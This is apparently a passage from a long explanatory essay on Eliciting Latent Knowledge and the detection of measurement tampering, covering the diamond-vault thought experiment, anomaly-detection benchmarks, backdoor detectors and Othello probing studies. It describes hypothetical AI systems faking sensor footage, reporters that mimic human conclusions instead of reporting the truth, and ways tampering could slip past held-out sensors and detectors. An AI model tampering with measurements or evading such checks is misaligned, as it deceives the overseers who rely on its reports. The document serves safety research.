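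The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the people's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the people's locations contains it. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
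|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door locks and the thief gives up | yes | yes | "yes" | "yes" |
| The thief carries the diamond out in view of the camera | no | no | "no" | "no" |
| The thief visibly tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens | no | no | "no" | "no" |
| The thief puts up a perfect false picture between two frames | no | yes | "no" | "yes" |

People can label the first three cases confidently, and both reporters match every label, so their loss is identical. The human simulator rejects any fake that a person would reject, including the photograph, even though it puts a diamond on the screen. The reporters differ only in the last case, where the footage would fool a person. Nobody can label that case correctly from the footage, so it can't help to separate the reporters.

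If the case gets into the training data with the wrong label, it favours the human simulator, just as raters' shared mistakes favoured false answers from the chatbot. Christiano and colleagues think developers could make such errors rare, for instance by having an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong, or by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better. They worry more about the tie, because even perfect labels would not break it.

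### Does the predictor model the diamond?

The distality problem arises twice here, once for the predictor's states and once for the reporter's answers.

In the earlier vault, the image came between the diamond and R, so R could never carry more information about the diamond than about the image. A predictor, by contrast, has to forecast the image before the camera records it, so the future image does not cause the predictor's present states. One of those states, D\*, might track whether the diamond will be in the vault, and another, I\*, whether the image will show a diamond. For a plan that fakes the footage, I\* would appear and D\* would not.

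Christiano and colleagues argue that we should expect something like D\*. Suppose a robber is going to steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that picture. Its calculations must then reflect the tampering somewhere, because a predictor that had missed it would have forecast an empty plinth.

That is a good argument for a state that tracks the tampering, but a weaker one for a state that tracks the theft. Elsewhere they describe a robber who rigs the camera to always show the diamond in place, and who will go through with the theft only if nobody can notice. Once he has rigged the camera, the footage will be the same whether or not he takes the diamond, so a predictor that has learned only to forecast footage could do so without determining whether he takes it. This might not matter to the owner, because an honest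 answer to "Is the camera showing what is really happening?" would be enough for her to reject the plan.

Even if the predictor has D\*, D\* may not be about the diamond by Shea's test, because matching the diamond lowers the predictor's loss only through the diamond's effect on the footage. The predictor also computes D\* from earlier footage and planned actions, so D\* carries at least as much information about those as about the diamond.

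Christiano and colleagues require less than Shea does. Their informal signs that a model knows some fact include a feature of its computation that correlates reliably with the fact, a lower loss caused by that correlation, and an output that would have scored much worse in the case at hand if the fact had been different. D\* could show all three signs in an ordinary theft. When the camera is rigged, the last sign is missing, because the same forecast would have scored just as well if the robber had left the diamond alone.

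They don't offer the list as a definition, and they leave doubtful cases to human judgement. "Latent knowledge" as they use the term is therefore closer to information that a system uses than to what philosophers call content. That may well be enough for guarding a diamond, because the owner needs a state that keeps tracking the diamond when the footage no longer does, and she can use it without a theory of what it means.

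### Tying the reporter to the right state

Even if the predictor has both states and D\* is about the diamond, the philosophers' question arises again for the reporter. Its "yes" could track D\* or what people would conclude from the footage, and both possibilities fit all the labels equally well, just as R fitted both the diamond and the pixels.

When a human simulator answers "yes" to faked footage, whether it has made an error depends on what its answer means, as it did for R during the thief's replay. The owner doesn't need to settle this, because the answer is useless to her either way.

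She does have to say what she wanted instead, which is surprisingly hard in general. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they can't specify precisely what the direct translator's functions should do, or even say why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the people's net both make good predictions because each corresponds in some way to reality, so translation should go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the people's net. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, describes the two nets the same way and says nobody at the organisation knows how to do the translation.

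Shea and other teleosemanticists are trying to define something very close to a correspondence between internal states and the world that explains why a system succeeds. So the idea of a direct translator already assumes some answer to their question. Christiano and colleagues reply that they can make progress without a general answer, because they only need examples in which a training method plainly fails.

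One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people see only how many cells are on in a large region, and they explain the changing counts by supposing that there are objects, including a kind that has five cells and moves diagonally. When asked whether one of these objects is at some spot, the direct translator looks for the five-cell pattern there, while the human simulator reduces the cells to counts and infers what the people would infer. If the two answers differ, the direct translator's is right, and we can see this without a theory of content.

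Christiano and colleagues don't judge a method by how it handles unclear cases. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running away is clearly theft, but replacing its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years is an unclear case.

### Trying to break the tie

One way to get labels for harder cases is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer gets the label wrong. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred. That reporter would match the operator's labels but miss any trick that depends on something no person understands.

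AI assistants could improve the people's understanding, but perhaps not enough. Christiano and colleagues suspect that training a network to predict well may take much less computation than training an assistant that can explain everything the network has learned.

Another approach is to penalise complexity in the reporter. This might favour the direct translator when the predictor is small, because the translator needs only something like a dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But as the predictor gets larger and more detailed, the dictionary may get longer while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty would eventually favour the simulator.

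A more sophisticated penalty uses the order of the predictor's computations. If the predictor computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera shows, a reporter restricted to early states should learn to report on the diamond. The robber with the rigged camera is a counterexample. Once he has rigged it, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, although he may not yet have decided whether to take it. A reporter that has learned to answer as early as possible can then answer "yes" before the predictor has predicted the theft.

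The contest ran in the following January and February and, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Sam Marks won a prize for suggesting that the reporter's answers should change smoothly. A robber might put a false picture in front of the camera in one second, then try again in half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt (about two thousandths of a second) the picture goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "no" to "yes". Penalising abrupt changes would expose the simulator if similar situations always produced similar activations, but they might not. A predictor could store its information as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence barely changes what is stored but greatly changes the situation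 described.

### Held-out sensors

A simpler idea is to install more sensors, but how much they help depends on where the causal chain breaks. Christiano and colleagues list ways footage of happy people could mislead, working outwards from the recorded data. The data may not come from the camera, the camera's light detectors may fail, or the camera may be facing a moving picture. Further out, the people may be lifelike machines or actors, or tiny computers may control some of their neurons. A second camera could reveal that the first is broken, but it would show the same actors.

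The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a version in which the owner installs extra cameras, microphones or seismographs and never asks the predictor to forecast their readings. The people who label the training cases see these readings, so they sometimes catch a fake that the main camera missed.

In such cases, a reporter that simulates a person watching only the main camera gets the label wrong, but one that simulates a person watching every sensor gets it right by predicting all the readings and reporting what that person would infer from them. Keeping the extra sensors secret may not help, because a capable system could detect them or guess where they are from the owner's past behaviour. Its guesses needn't be exact, since it can include any sensor that might be there.

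The owner could also train a model to forecast what any sensor would show, given a description of the sensor. People could then consult sensors that nobody has built. But the model's training examples all come from real sensors. Given a description of a sensor that doesn't exist, it may forecast what would appear in a data set where someone had entered a false description, which wouldn't help the owner. The intended answer is also unclear if the AI system would have found the sensor and tampered with it. And some fakes might escape detection by every possible sensor. The Center imagines tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and imitate them so well that, when someone breaks an egg, they make the cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk.

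Another proposal is to have a second AI system design an experiment that would expose a fake, perhaps by guiding the owner through building an X-ray machine. But tampering could also affect the experiment's equipment, and the experiment itself could create false evidence of tampering, making an untouched vault look suspicious. One response is to trust only short experiments, on the assumption that exposing an existing fake takes fewer steps than faking something from scratch.

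The Center's counterexample is tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps to do and N steps to undo. A simple fake takes 200 steps to make and 10 to expose, as the proposal assumes. The Center then describes a fake that takes 1,100 steps to make and 100 to expose, and says that exposing it takes more steps than tampering from scratch. That is wrong by the Center's own figures, since the simple fake took 200 steps to make. The argument does work for larger numbers. After 3,100 steps of tampering, exposing the fake would take 300 steps, which is more than 200, so the most thoroughly faked vault would look safer than an untouched one.

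The last proposal is to look for plans that resemble obvious tampering. A plan that makes the camera show a diamond should be nearly the same as one that makes it show something physically impossible, and people would recognise the second as tampering. This fails if small changes to the plan prevent any tampering. The AI system might begin by installing a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. If one action changes, the motors stop, so people have no obvious tampering to compare with the hidden kind.

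The Center claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are, because its method is to reject a proposal as soon as someone describes a plausible case, however rare, where it fails. Christiano and colleagues recommend setting up many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them against a system that searches for ways around them. The possibility of egg-imitating machines is no reason to leave out a second camera when the guard system has only modest ability.

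### Errors that nobody detects

Held-out sensors give training the variation that Balthazar's history of constant light lacked. When the camera and a held-out scale disagree, a reporter that follows the camera can't score perfectly. But a reporter that tracks some condition on all the readings together can still fit the training data perfectly. In the three-sensor vault that condition was a majority vote, and for the reporter it is "a person who saw all the readings would say yes".

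Guards could break the tie in that vault by checking the plinth, but Christiano and colleagues treat a person who goes in to look as one more sensor. In the worst case they consider, the AI system incapacitates her and writes her report itself. Even when she is safe and reports accurately, a human simulator can learn to predict her report along with the other sensor readings, as it can any evidence good enough to correct a label.

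Toads don't have this problem, because a toad that snaps at a worm-shaped pattern when there is no worm goes hungry, whether or not anyone could have detected the mistake. The reporter is penalized only for errors that somebody detects. This makes its case harder than the ones teleosemantics started from. Accepting some vagueness about content, as Shea does for the frog, won't help, because the reporter will still answer "yes" or "no" when the false picture goes up, and the owner will act on the answer.

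### The Alignment Research Center's later work

In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. He and his co-authors were most excited by the idea of asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, though they called this approach vague. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers would fit this expectation because the predictor's states for the two times are connected. The human simulator's answers would fit because it looks for a story that people would find consistent. Anyone who could identify these reasons could tell the reporters apart even when their answers were the same.

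The Alignment Research Center now concentrates on explaining networks rather than on training reporters. Its website describes its current research as producing formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account of the plan by one of its researchers, the main task is to use a network's connection strengths to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, without relying on samples of its behaviour.

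The same researcher lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". It would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons. He can't yet say how it would work, but he would still like to have it, since it might distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because someone hacked the cameras.

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), written on his return as executive director, sets out a similar plan. Researchers would explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and build a better loss from the predictions. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the work without people. He still believes that explaining the regularities people observe would help define a loss in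 terms of their causes, which in the vault would mean the diamond that causes the camera's picture. He writes that the Center has done little on this recently because the main obstacle is probably finding explanations at all.

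## Detecting measurements that have been tampered with

A predictor may forecast the same picture of a diamond whether the diamond stays in the vault or a robber fakes the footage. But it has to arrive at that picture differently in the two cases, and mechanistic anomaly detection tries to exploit the difference. Researchers collect cases in which they are sure that nobody tampered with the sensors and work out why the predictor normally forecasts a diamond. They then flag any new case in which it forecasts one for a different reason, without having to train a reporter to answer questions in words.

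### What counts as a reason

The Alignment Research Center, which proposed the method, explains it with a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same arrangement of atoms, but after the swap it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light the same way. The usual explanation would fail even if the copy were perfect down to the last atom, because atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances can't shift them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave a matching arrangement behind.

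Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, this method looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs. A vault painted bright orange should pass if the network processes it normally.

A "reason" here explains the network's output by its connection strengths and the inputs it usually receives. It leaves out the history of training, because training affects what the network does only through the connection strengths. Given the same trusted cases, an anomaly detector would therefore treat the two identical vault networks alike, although on Shea's account their states could differ in content because guards rewarded one network and a monitor rewarded the other.

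The Center wants an explanation weaker than a proof, since nobody expects to prove from a complex predictor's connection strengths that diamonds tend to stay where they are. It admitted that it had no adequate definition of such an explanation, so experimenters use stand-ins for "the same reason", such as similar activations.

### When normal cases have many reasons

Suppose the owner's supposedly clean cases, all showing a diamond on camera, divide up like this:

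| Why the camera shows a diamond | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 95% |
| The lock stopped a thief | 4.5% |
| A trapdoor caught a thief | 0.4% |
| Someone tampered with the camera, and nobody noticed | 0.1% |

She can't tell which of the network's reasons are bad, but she believes the bad ones account for at most a small share, ε, of the cases. Under the Center's rule, any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases could be the set of good ones. The rule flags a new case if any such set fails to explain it.

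If she sets ε at 0.2%, a list of reasons must cover at least 99.8% of cases. A list without tampering covers 99.9%, so it is allowed and the rule flags tampering. A list without the trapdoor covers only 99.6%, so it isn't allowed and trapdoor cases pass. If she sets ε at 0.5%, the list without the trapdoor is allowed too, and the rule flags a thief falling through the floor as well as faked footage. The rule avoids flagging a good reason only if that reason accounts for more than ε of cases. The Center thinks such false alarms are manageable.

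It presents new defences as a more serious concern. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, and the AI system then invents a way to stop a thief, the diamond stays on camera for a reason that never occurred during training. The detector may flag this legitimate defence just as it would flag tampering.

With only one sensor, the Center sees no way to fix this, because "the normal reason for the camera to show a diamond" doesn't specify which link in the causal chain is meant, which is the distality problem again. A second sensor might help. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. If you trace the causes backwards from the camera's picture through the light, and from the plate's reading through the weight, the first cause they share is the diamond. A new defence acts earlier in the chain than the diamond, so the sensors still agree because the diamond is there, whereas tampering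 makes them agree for some other reason. The detector should therefore check why the sensors agree, and not only why each reads "yes".

This use of two routes improves on Dretske's because it rules out "at least two sensors read yes" as the content of R. That condition always fitted R in the three-sensor vault, but it is an effect of the readings and so cannot be their common cause. The method might also exclude a glass copy of the right weight, if the predictor distinguishes objects finely enough. The Center put the proposal aside until it had a better account of explanation.

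### Reasons that nobody can tell apart

The method also assumes that someone can distinguish the normal reason from the abnormal one. The Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tests this assumption with a check for prime numbers. To test a number n, choose a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because, by coincidence, subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

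So a number can pass for two different reasons, and the test can't distinguish them. Better tests can, but mathematicians found those long after this one. Similarly, a predictor might forecast a good picture without containing anything that would let a practical calculation determine whether the picture is fake. No reporter could then learn to answer honestly, whatever loss its designers chose. The Center knows of no pair of clearly different mechanisms that can't be told apart efficiently. It still gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

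### A vault written in Python

The first experiments came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets, one of which models the vault as a short computer program. The vault is a list that initially contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" runs a few lines of code, and then a "robber" does the same. Three checks then test whether the shiniest item has a diamond's shine, whether the hardest item has a diamond's hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the list.

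| What the code does | Shine | Hardness | Word | Diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Removes the diamond | no | no | no | no |
| Removes it and leaves a very hard rock | no | yes | no | no |
| Does that and rewrites the other two checks to report a diamond | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rewrites the checks but leaves the diamond alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |

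Roger and colleagues call a case in which every measurement is positive a real positive if the outcome is real and a fake positive if it is not. The code in the table's fourth row produces a fake positive.

Each dataset has a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, in which they sometimes don't. The split imitates training in which an AI system first copies people, whose actions its overseers understand, and later learns from rewards, when the overseers may no longer understand what it does. A detector can learn from the inputs, the measurements and the label showing which set each case belongs to. The experimenters use the truth about the untrusted cases only for scoring.

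| Dataset | Outcome that matters | Measurements | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The Diamond object is still in the list | Shine, hardness, printed word | Code built from 29 simple templates |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really makes its target profit | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and reviews transactions | Stories in very simple English |
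| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | Three features that a rewritten version should then have | A restricted set of conditions |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Five to ten tests | Programs of at most four lines |

Each version of the vault dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training cases, and a tenth of the untrusted ones are fake positives. For the stories and the text properties, the language model GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "truth". The stories never describe what happens after the AI makes its plan, so GPT-4 had to judge what an auditor would find.

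### The detection techniques

All the techniques start with a language model that predicts the measurements from the input. The simplest baseline is to train a model on only the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, in the hope that it learns about the diamond and not about the checks. Another is to train a model on both sets, in the hope that it will be less confident about fakes.

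The most successful technique uses measurements that disagree. If the hardness check reads "yes" and the others read "no", something like tampering must have happened. The experimenters train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones. They then apply it to cases where every measurement is positive, hoping that a probe trained on failed attempts at tampering will also recognise successful ones.

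A "dirtiness" probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, which can be real or fake. Both differ from the trusted ones, but the fakes may differ more. Another method, probing after concept erasure, first removes from the activations the direction that best separates "all measurements positive" from the rest. A probe trained on the trusted set must then rely on the remaining information, which might be about the diamond.

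Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. The model still learns to predict each measurement separately, but the experimenters stop training its combined prediction on untrusted cases where every measurement is positive. The combined prediction might then depend on the model's information about the diamond rather than about tampering with each check. That explanation is doubtful, because half of the procedure worked about as well as the whole on the vault dataset.

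Each detector is scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. To estimate the best achievable score, the experimenters also trained a probe on the held-out truth labels.

| Dataset | Techniques that beat the baselines | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Inconsistency probe (0.93), dirtiness probe (0.91), exclusion fine-tuning (0.89), concept erasure | Higher than all four |
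| Generated stories | Inconsistency probe (best), dirtiness probe, concept erasure | Almost perfect, and far above all three |
| Text properties | Inconsistency probe (best), dirtiness probe | Well above both |
| Function correctness | None | Low, but well above the baselines |

Roger and colleagues write in one place that four techniques come close to the ceiling on the vault dataset, and in another that none does. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Redwood's shorter account of the work, reports that no technique comes close on any of the four datasets.

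If the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an overall score of 0.93 that caught 95% of the fakes would also reject about a third of the genuine cases. The owner could choose a cut-off without knowing which positives were real. The experimenters did this by fitting two bell curves to the unlabelled scores. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

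### Why the measurements have to disagree

The inconsistency probe can learn only if some tampering attempts partly fail, leaving measurements that disagree. A robber who took over the screen that displays all three results could change them together, and the training data might then contain no partial failures. Disagreement must also be a sign of tampering, which it isn't in the function dataset. A program that mishandles empty lists may pass four tests out of five without any tampering, so a probe trained on disagreement there learns to recognise ordinary bugs. This probably explains part of the probe's failure, although the model also predicted the measurements poorly.

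The inconsistency probe stopped working when the experimenters added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's measurements would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. They think the probe had learned to answer "Would the overseer find evidence of tampering?" instead of "Is there any tampering?" The two questions have the same answers throughout its training data, much as the direct translator and the human simulator gave the same answers on every case that people could label. Training an entire model on the task, without first training it to predict measurements, worked much better, and some versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

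### What a high score shows

A detector that separates real from fake positives may be tracking the diamond or the tampering. Code that rewrites the checks but leaves the diamond alone would distinguish the two, because only a tampering detector should reject it. Roger and colleagues removed such cases from the vault's scoring set because either kind of detector could be used to discourage tampering. That is sensible if the goal is to protect the diamond, but it means a high score cannot show whether the underlying state is about the diamond or the tampering.

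The experimenters also wrote the tampering themselves, and no AI system was trying to fool the checks or the detector. The vault detectors worked about equally well on kinds of code left out of training, so they hadn't just memorised particular tricks. But scores also changed little when the experimenters replaced the programming keywords with random letters. The model had probably learned patterns in the dataset that depended little on its earlier knowledge of Python, and a more realistic task might not contain such patterns.

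A reviewer of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objects that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do. Redwood's researchers give the example of a power plant, where the worst failures, such as not generating electricity, are concrete and show up quickly. They concede that research is harder, because people may not recognise good intermediate work until they have the full solution. The objection therefore mainly limits where the method applies, and is a weaker argument against using it where good measurements exist. The researchers argue in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* that detecting tampering is more likely to work than training a strong model with a weaker model's labels in general.

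### Newer detectors and larger models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are about twenty times the size of the model in the Python vault. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out names from Bob's group in hard questions with new names.

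Most of these detectors measure how far a case's activations lie from the trusted ones. One treats the trusted cases as a single cluster, while another compares each new case only with its nearest trusted neighbours, which should work better when there are several kinds of normal case. The neighbour-based detector scored slightly higher on average, with 0.85 against 0.82 on Mistral and 0.76 against 0.74 on Llama. No detector worked on every task. On questions about city populations, the average across detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule.

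Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, so the detectors had probably been reacting partly to the names "Alice" and "Bob" in the original version. They also flagged Bob-like cases about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. This is expected, since the method is designed to detect unusual processing, but it means an owner would get alarms even when the answer was right.

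Combining detectors may not help much. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier report from the same research group, found that using activations together with estimates of each component's effect on the answer did not significantly improve accuracy.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer detector that uses losses instead of activations. It makes many small random changes to a network's weights. After each change, it records the loss on a set of trusted inputs and the loss on the new input, treating the network's original answer as correct. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags an input as anomalous if its loss varies independently of the trusted inputs' losses.

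They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In each case, the trigger made the model reply with a hostile sentence.

| Model and trigger | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed tag | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
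| Gemma 2 2B, trained to make its activations look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The new detector outscored every activation-based one in these tests, but a planted backdoor may be easier to find than tampering. Keenan and colleagues say their detector succeeded because a backdoor must leave normal performance intact, so it relies on changes to the connection strengths that barely affect normal cases. A predictor forecasting faked footage still has to model diamonds, light and cameras as it normally does, and its losses might stay correlated with those on trusted cases. The method also needs far more computation than reading activations does, and its user must trust both the network's answers on the trusted cases and how it produced them.

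Naturally occurring errors may be even harder to detect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false passes, which are incorrect programs that passed automatic tests. Three AI models readily identified false passes written by a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. When two frontier models had written the programs, those same two models scored only 0.592 to 0.639, somewhat better than chance. GPT-5.6 did better in a single session, but its score was still far below every score on the small model's programs. With only two frontier models tested, this is weak evidence that false passes become harder to spot as the models writing them improve.

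## Testing whether an internal state follows the object or its sign

Tampering detectors check whether a whole case looks normal. A researcher can also single out one internal state and test what it follows:

1. Find a state that usually goes with the object.
2. Create cases in which the object and its usual sign come apart.
3. See which of the two the state follows.
4. Alter the state directly, leaving the input alone, and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

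In the vault, the second step could be carried out by covering the lens or replaying a recording. If the network sees only one frame from one camera, R must follow the pixels. A state can follow the diamond through a replay only if the network has other evidence, such as earlier frames or readings from a scale under the plinth.

A state that follows the sign may still be about the object. On Papineau's account, R can be about the diamond and misrepresent it during the replay. The test is more informative when a state passes, because a state that keeps following the diamond when the image no longer does is hard to interpret as about the image.

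The fourth step shows whether the network uses the state. Suppose a technician writes R into the activations while the vault is empty, and the alarm stays off. The alarm evidently depends on R, but it would stay off whether R meant "diamond" or "image of a diamond". To tell which one R means, the technician needs to find behaviour that would suit only one of those meanings.

### A board that the network never sees

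Researchers have taken this test furthest with networks trained to play Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network received only lists of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3", and never the rules or a picture of the board. Here the board is the object and the list of moves is its sign. The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. This rate rose to only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network had not just memorised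 games.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. The best probes got about 1.7% of squares wrong. Probes for an untrained network with random connections got about 26% wrong, which is still better than the 47% from always guessing "empty". The untrained network's activations carried information about the board only because they preserved some information about the moves.

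A probe can therefore find information that the network doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this could happen in Othello. The probe might learn the rules during its own training, recover the list of moves from the activations, and compute the board from those moves.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the network finish its calculation. They counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed, using the altered board to determine which moves were legal.

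| Altered board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could occur in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not occur in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is more striking because no sequence of legal moves leads to those boards, so the edit can't have worked by making the network treat the game as another one it had seen.

The probes in this experiment were small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the worry that such a probe, rather than the model, might have computed the board. Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which only add up activations with fixed weights and so can compute very little, but these were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes work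 well if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is, so its colour depends on a combination of owner and turn that no weighted sum can express. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations also changes the predicted moves as expected.

### Different moves, same board

Two lists of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that follows the board should allow the same continuations after both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops tests based on this idea. The network trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games did not. The championship network would allow a move after one list of moves and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a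 small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

Checking only whether the next move is legal can miss such failures. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random stores nothing about the board, yet its move is legal on more than 99% of boards.

They also trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time, and their internal states appeared to encode the taxi's location. But the street map implied by their predictions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets, and their route planning broke down when there were detours. A probe for location would not have revealed these problems.

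The same research group later identified a subtler alternative to the board, the set of legal next moves. In a random game, the board affects the next move only by determining which moves are legal. Once this set is known, the board therefore gives no further information about the token that the training loss checks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Othello networks on small new tasks and examined how they generalised. The networks treated two different boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

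Fine-tuning changes a network, so these results concern what it learns easily and may not show what its original states did. Still, Li and colleagues' edits do not rule out the possibility that the states track which moves are legal rather than the board itself, because each edit changed both. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves using activations from the same kind of network, but they left altering those activations to future work. A sharper experiment would change a disc without affecting which moves are legal now, then check whether the network's predictions differ later in the game, when that disc matters.

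### Same moves, different boards

The converse experiment keeps the moves fixed and changes the board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) does this with invented variants of Othello. In one, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. The same opening moves can be legal in both NoMidFlip and standard Othello but lead to different boards.

They trained a network on an equal mixture of the two games, without labelling them. An ambiguous opening could come from either game, so the best prediction had to take both into account. The network's activations carried information about both boards and about how likely each game was. The researchers then altered a few components in the middle layers that help to distinguish the games. Before the edit, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just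 one game. Pushing the components one way raised this share to 68%, and pushing them the other way reduced it to 1%. The input moves stayed the same, so the edit caused the change.

The result was different for a third game, DelFlank, which removes trapped discs from the board and has looser rules about where players can move. A random DelFlank game therefore soon includes a move that ordinary Othello forbids. Of 20 million training games, the researchers expected about 19 to remain ambiguous between the two games at move 10, and at most one after move 12. On longer ambiguous games, probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Altering an early layer raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%.

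Training put little pressure on the network to track a second board in cases that almost never arose, which fits the earlier argument about constancy mechanisms. A researcher who tested only games that were obviously DelFlank would have found an accurate internal board and missed the failure.

### Objects hidden from view

Video offers a simple way to separate an object from its image. When a ball rolls behind a screen, it still exists, but no pixels show it. Psychologists test infants by lifting the screen to reveal either the ball or an empty space and measuring how long the infants look. With a video model, a researcher can compare prediction errors for the two endings. If the model has kept track of the ball, its error should be larger when the ball has vanished. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the impossible video produces the larger error, and chance is 50%.

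Garrido and colleagues used this method in 2025. A model trained to predict abstract features of the missing parts of a video did far better than chance, while models that predicted pixels performed closer to chance. This is good evidence against the simplest proximal interpretation, that the model's states are about only the pixels currently on the screen.

It is harder to rule out that the state is about earlier pixels. It might mean "ball-shaped pixels reached the edge of the screen and have not come out", which is true whenever a ball is hidden there in the ordinary way. To test this, the experimenter could use a mirror to show a trapdoor opening behind the screen. The ball's own pixels would have the same history as before, but the ball would be gone. She could also erase the candidate state while the ball was hidden and see whether the model then predicted an empty space.

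### Models trained to err for Bob

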